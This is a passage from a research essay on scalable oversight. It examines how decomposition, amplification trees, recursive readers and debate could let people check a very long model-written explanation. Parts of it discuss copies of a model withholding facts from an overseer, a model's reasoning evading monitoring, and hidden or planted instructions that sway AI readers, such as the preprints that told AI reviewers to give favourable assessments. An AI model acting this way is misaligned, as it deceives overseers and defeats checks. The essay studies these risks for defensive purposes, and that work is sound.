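The rise to 0.587 could be chance, but the rise to 0.627 was statistically significant. The larger rise depended on people having already judged every part correctly. Without their verdicts, dividing the text gave a slightly lower score than leaving it whole, even with well-matched evidence. When a model supplied the verdicts instead, F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with all the articles repeated. On MMM-Fact, a larger collection with neither human verdicts nor matched evidence, division lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. In the guidebook, the definitions and premises that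 a part relies on play the role of matched evidence, and dividing the text doesn't supply them.

Akhter and colleagues also tried two models as judges of the smaller claims. One declined to decide on 35 per cent of them, against 16 per cent for the other, and its verdicts were clearly worse overall. But with matched evidence, the final verdicts based on its answers were almost as good, scoring 0.584 against 0.596. This is weak evidence for letting a judge answer "can't tell", because the scores varied a lot between runs. If that answer is allowed, the aggregation rule must also cover it.

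### What a part loses when it leaves the text

A judge who receives only part 655 of the guidebook may come across the word "mask", which part 12 defines as the dark fur around a dog's eyes. Part 1 may include a note that all descriptions are of adult dogs, and an exception may appear 300 pages later. Without these passages, the judge might reject a good part as unclear or, worse, fill the gap with a sensible guess and approve a bad one.

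Fact-checkers usually have a model rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2025) point out in *DNDSCORE* that this works against the purpose of dividing the text, which is to isolate each fact, because rewriting adds information. Any added information could itself be wrong, so the judge has more to check. One way around this is to keep the year and the exclusion as separate units, as TriQua does, so that the judge sees the full statement but can mark the error in one part of it.

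The choice of unit makes little difference on short biographies. Liu and colleagues compared automatic scores with human scores, both from 0 to 1, for 157 of the ChatGPT biographies. With their main model as the checker, the average error was 0.082 for TriQua, 0.085 for a system that uses bare three-part statements and 0.090 for VeriScore. But the human score was also the share of single facts that were supported, so the comparison can't reveal errors that dividing a text into facts would hide.

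*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes restoring missing context to a claim only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false or from false to true. But someone must already have the missing context to apply this test, and in a million-word text only a model is likely to find it.

Models divide short texts well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 answers they came from. One claim misstated its source, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking veterinary answers, made mostly minor mistakes in 11 of the 120 segments it divided. Correcting these mistakes by hand changed the scores by an average of 0.006 across all 120 segments.

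In answers this short, a missing definition is usually a few lines away. If the same share of claims made no sense alone, a million-word text would contain about 7,000 such claims, and the missing definitions could be anywhere in it. A prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the model reply "Cannot be decontextualized". A similar option would help here, because a judge should know when context is missing.

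### When every part passes and the whole is wrong

Some errors are not in any part. Suppose the guidebook contains these three passages:

> Part 212: An adult male husky weighs less than 30 kilograms, and an adult male malamute weighs more.
>
> Part 655: To tell a male husky from a male malamute, look up the dog's weight in the register. If the figure is over 30, the dog is a malamute.
>
> Part 1,480: The register gives every weight in pounds.

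Part 212 is a fair rule for typical dogs, part 655 looks like a direct application of it, and part 1,480 correctly describes the register. A person judging any one of these parts would pass it. But a male husky of 24 kilograms appears in the register as 53, so anyone who follows the guidebook will call him a malamute. Extra context could even make the mistake harder to see, because the obvious passage to show the judge of part 655 is part 212, which suggests that the figures are in kilograms. The rule "all must hold" doesn't help either, because every part passes.

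Language models make errors of this kind without any intent to deceive. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked models to write biographies for 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure of the same name, so each fact has support and the biography scores 100 per cent on FActScore. To fix this, Chiang and Lee group the facts that a reader would take to be about one person and check each group against one person's page. This lowered the scores by 8 to 16 per cent for two of the three models whose output people annotated.

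True statements can also mislead through their order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built 1,303 test cases from television transcripts and books. Each case has a correct summary and versions that keep the events but change their order. In one correct summary, Mike is violent, and then Amy leaves him and goes out with John. The reordered version makes the outing seem to provoke the violence. A checker's score is the chance that it rates a correct summary above a reordered one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. With GPT-4o mini as the checker, FActScore, which checks facts one at a time, got 50.5 per cent, and reading the whole summary got 64.2. A method that also compares the order of events got 65.3, though it did slightly worse than whole-summary reading on the subtlest changes. GPT-4o mini is a small and dated model, and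 a current one would probably do better with the whole summary. It would gain little from checking the events one at a time, because both versions contain the same events.

Omissions cause a similar problem. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that gets nearly every fact right but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A person judging a single part would not report this omission, because it is not an error in any one part.

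Both remedies add a particular relation, identity or order, to the list of things to check. In some tasks the list is complete from the start. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule, which is free of conflicts if it meets every requirement about speakers and rooms, so checking those requirements is enough. For the guidebook, somebody would have to think to add a check that part 655 and the register use the same unit.

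The tree is unlikely to lead anyone to compare parts 655 and 1,480, because they lie in different halves of the text. A judge who compares each summary with the nodes below it would see the two halves together only at the top. The summaries there have one word for every thousand in the text, and summaries much lower in the tree would probably have already omitted a unit of weight.

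## Answering a question from the text with delegated readers

Someone who summarises a long text in advance has to guess what people will later need from it, and can easily leave out something like a unit of weight. In amplification, delegated readers know the question before they start reading, so they can report an odd detail that a general summary would omit.

### One forecasting question, step by step

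Christiano's first example was forecasting, so suppose that the million words hold what a model learned from years of past forecasting questions. A health official asks whether hospitals in one European region will record more flu admissions this January than last January. The official supplies two current facts: Australia has just had a bad flu season, and fewer people than usual have had a vaccination. Four passages in the text bear on the answer:

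> Part 90: A bad flu season in Australia often comes before a bad one in Europe.
>
> Part 610: The Australian season is a poor guide if the dominant strain has since changed.
>
> Part 1,133: When fewer people get vaccinated, more people over 65 end up in hospital.
>
> Part 1,702: This region's hospitals changed their counting rules last spring, and the new rules give figures about 10 per cent higher.

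The official doesn't know that any of these passages exist. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The official splits the question into three. Which early signs point to a bad season? When do those signs fail? Can one compare this January's figures with last January's?
2. Each of 2,000 assistants receives one part of 500 words, the three smaller questions and the original one. It replies in at most 50 words and gives the number of the part, or replies that the part contains nothing relevant.
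3. Further assistants merge ten reports at a time into one of at most 50 words, until a single report remains.
4. The official reads that report and follows up. If it mentions new counting rules, the official can send an assistant back to part 1,702 to find out how much difference they make, or just read the part.
5. The official settles on a probability, such as 70 per cent.
6. The developer repeats all this for a sample of other questions, and trains a model to predict the answers that people reached.

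A lot depends on the first step. If the official hadn't asked about comparing the figures, the assistant with part 1,702 might have found nothing about early signs to report. Sending the original question along gives the assistant a second chance to notice relevant material.

Answering the question takes 2,000 first reports and 223 merging steps (200, then 20, then 2, then 1). Each assistant reads at most 500 words, but together they read about 1.11 million. *War and Peace* has about 566,000 words, or 753,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process), according to *You don't need long context* (2026). At that ratio of tokens to words, and at the prices in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, one question costs about $22. This estimate leaves out the assistants' instructions and any reasoning they do before replying.

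A hospital might pay $22 for a good forecast, but the objective requires an answer for every example in D, and a billion examples would cost $22 billion for each candidate text. Running the tree on 10,000 random questions would cost $220,000, and the distilled model f would supply the remaining answers. Christiano pointed out that f only has to be accurate for texts close to the current best one, so training it may not be much harder than training an ordinary predictor. If the search changes one part of the text, the tree only has to redo one first report and the four merged reports above it for each sampled question.

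### What the reports lose on the way up

The news about counting rules has to pass through five reports, the first one and four merged ones. If each report drops it 2 per cent of the time, it reaches the official about 90 per cent of the time (0.98⁵). But the official needs all four passages, and if the losses are independent, all four arrive only 67 per cent of the time. Raising that to 99 per cent would require each report to drop a needed fact only about once in 2,000 times.

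A flatter tree loses fewer facts at the same error rate. If each assistant merged 45 reports instead of ten, a fact would pass through three reports and arrive 94 per cent of the time. But each merging assistant would have to reduce up to 2,250 words to 50, so it would probably drop facts more often.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a tree like this on whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages and the model summarised each one. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, the model summarised the result, and so on, usually for three levels above the passages. To give the model some context, the program also showed it its earlier summaries from the same level.

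The labellers who trained the model didn't need to read the books, because they judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. They wrote example summaries and chose between pairs of summaries written by the model. Reading a book took a labeller more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, over 50 times as long in total as one task in the tree. But above the lowest level, the text given to the model consisted of other summaries. If one of these was wrong, a summary that repeated the mistake would look accurate to the labeller.

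For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15 per cent got a 5. People's summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average the model's were clearly worse. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the model's work on any single kind of task in the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level.

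The summaries often read as lists of events. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that the method would miss details that turn out to matter only later, as in a mystery, or resentment that builds through hints too small for any chapter summary to mention. Unimportant details sometimes reached the final summary. A version trained only to imitate people's summaries condensed Barack Obama's memoir into a few lines, one of which mentions a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is.

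Current models would avoid many of these mistakes, but any fixed summary still loses detail as it gets shorter. Wu and colleagues had another model answer questions about books from the summaries alone. On a measure of overlap with the correct answers, it scored 21.0 with the longer summaries one level below the top and 18.5 with the final summary. They thought it would have helped to let labellers consult the original text when a summary was confusing, but their models couldn't take in enough of it. OpenAI has since found the same problem in its coding tool, where repeated summaries of a long session can leave out why an earlier fix failed. It now has Astra keep notes and search the earlier material directly. In the flu question, the official can use part numbers to go back down the tree to the earlier material, but only if the report mentioning a number has reached them.

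### Readers that choose their own division

Wu and colleagues' program cut every book in the same way, whereas Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model decide how to divide the text. The text is stored outside the model, as a variable in a Python programming session. The model starts with only the text's length, its opening and a description of how to access the rest. It then writes code to search and divide the text, print excerpts and call another model on the pieces. The session stores the results, and the model continues until it has an answer.

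For the flu question, the model might search for the word "flu" and send assistants only to passages that contain it. This takes little computation, but it would miss part 1,702 if that part discusses hospital records without mentioning flu. The model could also write a short loop that sends an assistant to each of the 2,000 parts, which is the tree's first step.

Zhang and colleagues compared several versions, with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini as its assistants. BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers lie in a few of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires a model to classify almost every entry in a long list and then combine the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider almost every pair of entries. Scores are out of 100.

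| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the text directly | 0 (does not fit) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Text outside the model, no assistants | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of assistants | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

When the task was to find a few documents, keeping the text outside the model produced nearly all the gain, and assistants added little. Assistants helped much more when the answer depended on every entry. OOLONG-Pairs is the closest test to the comparison that would have brought together the kilograms and pounds in the dog guidebook. GPT-5 on its own failed that test almost completely, even though the text fitted easily in its context window.

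More levels don't always help. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, fell from 48.0 to 26.0 on OOLONG when its assistants could have assistants of their own, because it often wrote faulty code and the extra level gave it more chances to do so. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with two other open models. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG by reading directly, 60.0 with one level of assistants and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1 with one level and fell to 33.7 with two. The zero is misleading, since Wang found that DeepSeek had worked out the answers but hadn't given them in the required format. With 20 questions per condition and a single run, these results are only suggestive, but they count against assuming that more levels improve reading.

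In one of Wang's failures, the task was to find some "special magic numbers" hidden in a long document. With two levels of assistants, DeepSeek answered from what it already knew, giving the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126), which had nothing to do with the document. This kind of failure matters particularly for an explanatory text, because Christiano's f has to estimate what follows if the text is true. A reader who answers the flu question from prior knowledge makes the text look better or worse than it is.

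The official might not notice, because each assistant sends its answer up the tree without the work behind it. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a design in which a model that hands over a subtask gets back only the result, and the assistant's intermediate steps are discarded to keep the working text short. A developer who wants people to check the assistants would have to save those steps somewhere else.

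### What delegation adds when one model can read the whole text

GPT-3 needed a book split into about 200 passages. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists a context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. That is enough for *War and Peace* but not quite enough for the million-word explanation. Two readers could cover the explanation between them, so it is fair to ask why 2,000 would be needed.

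Direct reading has done well in some tests. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,124 questions about 103 full-length novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6 per cent correctly with the whole novel in its context window, and 60.6 per cent when it had to search for passages. No model that searched did better than 64.8 per cent. But the searching models could make only eight requests, each returning three short passages, so they saw at most about 12,000 tokens, roughly 5 per cent of an average English novel in the collection. We can therefore infer little from this test about a tree in which somebody reads every part.

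These were models from mid-2025, and models have since become better at finding things in a long text. One test hides eight similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the reply to one of them. On conversations of 512,000 to one million tokens, OpenAI reports 96.3 per cent for Astra and 73.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own figures. Combining facts from many places is harder, and *SCOUT* (2026) warns that near-perfect scores on simple searches give the false impression that models have mastered long texts.

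Making sure that nothing else in the text matters is also hard. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models lists of about 128,000 tokens and asked for a run of words that met certain conditions. They then asked for all such runs. Each list still contained only one, so the correct answer was the same, but most models did much worse, though Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. The models date from early 2026 and could write at most 16,000 tokens each, so newer models with a higher limit may not have this trouble.

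Irrelevant text can also make evidence harder to find. In a test that accompanies *Narrative World Model* (2026), a memory system for long fiction, a model answered questions about a story using all the earlier chapters, typically about 80,000 tokens. It did no better than when given a selection about a seventh as long, and much worse than when given only the chapters that held the answer. The full set of chapters contained the evidence, but the model often failed to pick it out, while the selection sometimes left out the right chapters. An assistant reading 500 words has much less to distract it, but it also lacks the surrounding text that would explain what "her hand" means.

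If direct reading becomes reliable enough, the main remaining advantage of delegation will be that a person can check it. Suppose Astra reads the text in two halves and cites parts 90 and 1,702. The official can read both in four minutes, but can't check the implied claim that nothing else in a million words bears on the question. In the tree, that claim breaks up into about 2,000 smaller ones, and a person can test any of them by reading one part for two minutes. Being able to check matters more if models' accounts of their thinking become less informative. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where it was told to evade monitoring, though Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

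A developer could also combine the two methods. Reading directly costs about $13 per question at Astra's price, and the developer could run the full tree on a sample of questions and look into those where the two methods' answers differ.

### Trained readers and unfamiliar questions

Barnes's footnote requires an aligned reader, and splitting the work among 2,000 assistants doesn't remove that requirement. The assistants will usually be copies of one model, with the same blind spots. If that model had some reason to keep the counting rules from the official, every copy that found the rules could omit them, and each omission would look like an ordinary judgement about relevance.

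Amplification is meant to build trust from the bottom up. A person can read one part of the text and judge whether an assistant's report on it is fair. Developers train assistants on many such judgements, and these assistants then help people judge the merged reports. Wu and colleagues' labellers followed the first half of this plan, but they judged the upper levels without looking at the levels below. In a full version, the person judging a merged report could have assistants trace any sentence in it back to the text.

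Training also brings back the worry about unfamiliar questions, since an assistant trained only on past flu seasons may behave differently when the question is about next January. Christiano replies that developers should train the assistants on questions from both D and D\*. They can do this even though nobody knows the correct answers for D\*, because the assistants learn to report what a person would conclude from a passage, not to predict what will happen in January. A person can judge a report on part 1,702 just as well when the question is about next January as when it is about a January three years ago.

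His other safeguard was that the plausibility check should consult every passage, meaning all 2,000 parts in the tree. This guards against a passage going unread, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has read each passage with this question in mind. An assistant can judge the plausibility of part 1,702 sensibly and still misread what it implies for January, so both halves of the reply are necessary.

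Even together, they protect only average performance, and a failure too rare to appear in training could still remain. Delegation increases the risk for each question, because answering one uses 2,223 reports. If an assistant fails badly once in a million reports, about one question in 450 will involve such a failure.

One commenter asked whether an image classifier trained by Christiano's method would still misclassify adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model go wrong. Christiano said it would because, like existing classifiers, it would be trained to imitate people's judgements.

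### Text that sways its machine readers

A passage of text can mislead a model in the same way, and the search for Z could produce one by accident. Learned models of human judgement score each text, and the search keeps the one with the highest score. If some turn of phrase makes those models rate a passage as more plausible than a person would, the search will tend to select texts that use it. A commenter on Christiano's proposal suggested that a large Z might even contain patterns that in effect train the model that reads it, and that look little like anything a person would write.

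People have already tried a cruder version on purpose. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions in preprints (papers posted before peer review) telling any AI reviewer to give a favourable assessment. They hid the instructions in white letters or in type too small for a person to notice.

A developer can easily deal with invisible type by reducing the explanatory text to plain characters before anyone reads it. An instruction in ordinary type would be harder to exclude. For example, a sentence in part 1,701 might say that the next part is out of date and that readers need not report it. This could be honest editorial advice, or it could be there because it raised the text's score. The official would want to know about it either way, but an assistant that obeyed the sentence wouldn't pass it on.

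Dividing the text limits the damage somewhat. The assistant that reads part 1,701 doesn't handle part 1,702, and it can influence the rest of the tree only through a 50-word report. To spread further, the sentence would have to persuade its reader to repeat it, and then persuade the next four. In a single model that reads everything, one sentence could affect how it reads all the rest. Models that write their own code may be even more exposed, since a passage that influences them could affect what they run as well as what they report. Zhang and colleagues describe the best guardrails for their recursive readers as highly underexplored.

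A developer could also plant misleading instructions in practice texts and train the assistants to report them instead of obeying them. People would have to write those instructions or at least recognise them. They can do that with a plain command, but not with a phrase that looks harmless to a person and sways only the model. The official could read all of a page containing such a phrase without finding anything wrong.

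## Having two models dispute the text before a judge

If all the assistants in a tree are copies of one model, a fact that the model misses or withholds may never reach the official. Debate adds a second model that gains by pointing it out. Debate can help the official both use the text and check it.

### Arguing about what the text implies

In the flu example, suppose that two copies of a model can search all one million words, and that both know the facts about this winter. One argues that the region's hospitals will record more flu admissions than last January, and the other argues that they won't. A short debate might go like this:

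1. The first debater quotes part 90, which links a bad Australian season to a bad European one, and part 1,133, which links low vaccination to hospital admissions among older people.
2. The second debater quotes part 610, which warns that the Australian season is a poor guide if the dominant strain has changed, and argues that it has.
3. The first debater answers that part 1,133 applies to any strain. It also quotes part 1,702, on the new counting rules that give figures about 10 per cent higher.
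4. The official, acting as judge, decides which answer the quoted passages support better.

The official reads four passages and a few hundred words of argument. One debater is more likely to win if it quotes the passage about counting rules directly, whereas in the tree of assistants that information reached the official only if it was kept through five rounds of summarising.

The debaters can defend answers other than a plain yes and a plain no. Barnes told Filan that she and her colleagues had switched from asking judges whether a claim was true to asking which of two answers was better, because even "true" proved hard to define. One debater could then defend a probability of 70 per cent and the other 50 per cent. A hedged answer can beat a confident one if its defender shows that the confidence is unwarranted. This suits the objective, since f has to give probabilities.

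The judge also has to set aside their own knowledge, which is harder when a debater appeals to it. A debater who objects that a greyhound on snow is obviously not a husky, whatever the white-pixel rule implies, will probably sway a judge who knows dogs. Developers could bar arguments that don't cite a passage or a fact about x, but this restriction would be hard to apply because nobody can understand a passage without some background knowledge.

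A judge might even abandon the rules. Barnes gave the deliberately silly example of a debater who tells the judge they will suffer horribly unless they pick its answer. She suggested banning some kinds of rhetoric and having other people or models watch for suspicious persuasion, but she wasn't confident that these measures would be enough.

### Arguing about whether the text is sound

One model defends the text and another, the critic, attacks it. The judge reads only the passage that the dispute narrows to.

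Take the tree of 2,000 parts again, with the rule that the top needs both nodes below it to pass and every other summary needs six of its ten. The dispute narrows as follows:

1. The defender claims that both nodes below the top pass. The critic picks the one that it thinks fails.
2. The defender names six of the ten nodes below that one and claims that all six pass. If the critic is right, at most five of the ten pass, so at least one of the six is wrongly listed. The critic picks it.
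3. They repeat the second step twice more, which brings them to a single part.
4. The judge reads that part. If it is unsound the critic wins, and otherwise the defender does.

The judge needs about two minutes to read the part alone, or ten minutes to read every node on the path to it. If the rule is that every part must hold, the critic can skip the tree and name a bad part directly.

As Barnes described debate to Filan, one debater has an internal tree of claims, and the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a sound leaf, the judge can infer that the tree has no flaws. But a single transcript shouldn't convince anyone unless they have reason to think that the second debater would have found and raised a flaw if there were one. Training is supposed to provide that reason.

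Barnes developed a structured game like this because unstructured debate had failed. In her experiments, people who knew some physics debated problems in front of judges who didn't, recruited through the online labour market Mechanical Turk. When one debater attacked a flaw, the other could dodge the criticism, pretend it was about something else, or claim to have found a flaw in the attacker's own case. The judge couldn't tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters usually could, so Barnes let them choose what to examine next and deducted a small part of their score for each choice.

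Suppose a debater earns 1 point for a win and loses 0.05 for each choice. A critic who knows of a real fault loses 0.20 on the four choices above, wins, and ends with 0.80. A bluffing critic has the same amount deducted and loses the dispute. Without the deduction, a dishonest debater could steer every dispute towards a side question that nobody can settle, and a method that mostly produces draws would be useless.

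A critic can also bring together passages that are far apart. To expose the guidebook's confusion of kilograms and pounds, it could quote parts 212, 655 and 1,480 side by side, and the judge could read all three in six minutes. The rules would have to let the critic cite several parts at once, because the path above ends at one faulty part, whereas here no part is faulty on its own. The critic would also have to notice the conflict, which may be hard because 2,000 parts form about two million pairs.

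### Cross-examination

The narrowing can still fail if a debater changes what its words mean. In one of Barnes's physics problems, the question is what happens to the water level when a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside it melts. A debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice with its air bubble in another. A judge who saw only one part couldn't notice the switch.

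Barnes's remedy was cross-examination. The developer saves a copy of the debater from the moment when it made the statement, and the opponent asks that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which meaning will be convenient later. If it picks one, the debater is stuck with that meaning, and if it picks at random, asking several times will expose the contradiction. People can't do this in their own debates, but it is easy with a language model, because the developer only has to remove the later messages from its context. (It doesn't guarantee that separate debates about the same text will reach consistent verdicts.)

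A more thorough version makes one debater write out its whole case before the other picks a step to attack. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge would then have to read. They represent the problem as a circuit, which is a network of simple operations called gates. Each gate takes two bits (values of 0 or 1) and produces one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Alice claims that the circuit's final output is 0, Bob claims that it is 1, and they proceed as follows:

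1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts this or gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final gate, he can simply point to that.
3. The judge checks the gate that Bob chose and nothing else.

If the true output is 1, Alice cannot win. Either she writes 1 for the final gate and contradicts herself, or at least one of her values is false. If one is false, Bob can point to the first false value in the order the circuit computes them. That gate's inputs are all correct, so the value Alice wrote for its output doesn't follow from them. If the true output is 0, Alice can write down the correct values, and Bob will have no error to point to.

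The number of bits the judge reads follows directly. Picking out one gate among a given number, the circuit's size, takes log₂(size) bits. The judge then reads one bit for the gate's output and two for its inputs, which gives

log₂(size) + 3

For a million gates, the logarithm is about 20, so the judge reads about 23 bits. For a billion gates, the judge reads about 33. Alice still has to write out a million or a billion values, so only the judge saves time. The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge needs to read at least log₂(n) of them, or about 20 when n is a million.

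Writing everything out also avoids a weakness of following a single path through the circuit. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors analyse a version in which the debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which of a gate's inputs to follow, until they reach one of the circuit's original inputs. The judge reads one bit for each level and then that original input. The judge therefore reads little when the circuit is wide and shallow, but much more when it is a long chain of reasoning, because the path could run through most of the gates.

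In the explanatory text, the closest equivalent to a gate would be a part whose conclusion rests on, say, two other parts. Bob would need only 11 bits to identify one of the 2,000 parts, and the judge would read three parts, or 1,500 words, in six minutes. But the proof relies on assumptions that this version doesn't meet.

The proof assumes that both debaters are all-powerful, so Bob finds any error. Real models can miss errors, and some flaws may be too hard for any realistic debater to find. The proof also assumes that everyone knows the circuit, including which two inputs feed each gate. A million words of prose don't come with such a plan, so a model would have to list the premises of every part. If the list left one out, the judge could check the wrong passages and approve a bad inference.

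Finally, the proof counts bits rather than human judgements. Checking a gate takes only a look at a four-row table, but deciding whether one statement about dogs follows from two others takes understanding, and the judge may get it wrong. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open whether debates between real language models would need as little reading as the formula predicts, and how the count would change if the judge also had to consult human values.

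### When each step needs a person's judgement

An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), puts human judgement into the proof from the start. It takes the example of a model that drafts a long legal contract. Every passage has to be right, because a single character can matter; the paper cites a Vox article about a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million. Whether a passage is right depends on how people would interpret it, so no program can check it. Having an expert read the entire contract to produce one training label would be far too expensive.

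They prove that two debaters can reduce the expert's work to a fixed number of judgements, however long the contract is. As in the circuit game, one debater lays out the full reasoning, the other names a step, and a person judges only that step. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. For reasoning with T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T, which is not much more than doing the reasoning once. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

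The debaters constantly have to predict what a person would say about a step. An actual person sees only the disputed step, and only during training. Once the system is in use, people accept the first model's answer unless the second objects.

People also disagree, so a second theorem allows for judgements that vary. In the example, the first model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and must leave out any study with a clear flaw. When it leaves one out, it must state the probability that a person would call the study flawed, such as 75 per cent. If the second model objects, the developer asks a group of people whether the study is flawed. The first model wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75 per cent.

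This can take an enormous number of people. The number asked about one disputed step is 192 × d² × log 100, where d is 150K and K limits how far the final verdict can move when people's judgements of the steps shift slightly. Even if K is only 1, the formula gives about 20 million answers with natural logarithms. The version of the proof that the researchers checked by computer uses different constants. The formula is meant to prove that the number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning, but a fixed number can still be very large.

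K also depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Under "all must hold", lowering each step's chance of passing from 100 to 99.9 per cent cuts a 2,000-step text's chance to about 14 per cent. The drop for the whole text is about 860 times the drop for each step, so K is at least 860. The theorem saves work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 45 here. The theorem therefore doesn't help with a text judged by this rule unless people agree almost perfectly on every step.

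The guarantee covers only reasoning that a person could have checked by reading all of it. It can apply to a contract, but not to a text written in concepts that people don't have. The debaters also have to predict human judgement very accurately, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions. A later paper, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), studies whether a single model could convince the judge in this setting without an opponent.

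### Early experiments with stories the judge hadn't read

Most early experiments tested whether debate helps someone answer questions about a text they have had little or no time to read. They used QuALITY, a collection of long passages with multiple-choice questions.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Writers who had read a story argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, in at most 500 characters, and picked out one to three quotations. The 194 judges then had 90 seconds with the story and any quotations or arguments their group received. At 250 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 7 per cent of the story. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations, and adding the arguments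 didn't help.

Because the writers hadn't responded to each other, the same research group tried again with a round of rebuttals. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they kept the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges could decline to answer, and in some rounds the payments gave them more reason to do so. After the rebuttals, the results were as follows, in per cent:

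| What judges had, besides limited time with the story | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| Quotations, with more reason to decline | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| Quotations, arguments and rebuttals, with more reason to decline | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference to how often judges were right or wrong. If anything, they were slightly more harmful when judges had little reason to be cautious.

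Later experiments were more favourable to debate, but most compared it with a different baseline, such as consultancy, in which a single expert tries to persuade the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges who heard a debate were significantly more accurate than those who heard a consultant, and needed less information. Debate also worked better with skilled human debaters than with AI debaters, while consultancy worked worse with skilled consultants. This is encouraging if models are going to become more persuasive. But beating a consultant who is wrong half the time doesn't show that debate helps a judge more than a few good quotations would.

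In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and ran debates with the answers swapped between the two sides, so that a judge who favoured one position wouldn't distort the result. Debate helped here too. However, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding the right quotation rather than from testing an argument.

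Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters against copies of themselves and compared several formats. In double consultancy, the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer, and the two never respond to each other. Judges' accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Format | Easy questions | Hard questions |
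|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5 | 56.7 |
| Two separate consultants | 82.2 | 62.0 |
| Debate | 82.5 | 65.7 |

Hearing both sides accounts for nearly all of debate's advantage on the easy questions and more than half of it on the hard ones. One-turn debates also led to verdicts as accurate as those from two-turn debates.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests beyond hidden stories to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. But when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate in these tests sometimes did worse than letting the judge answer alone, according to a later summary in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang,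 Chen and colleagues, 2026).

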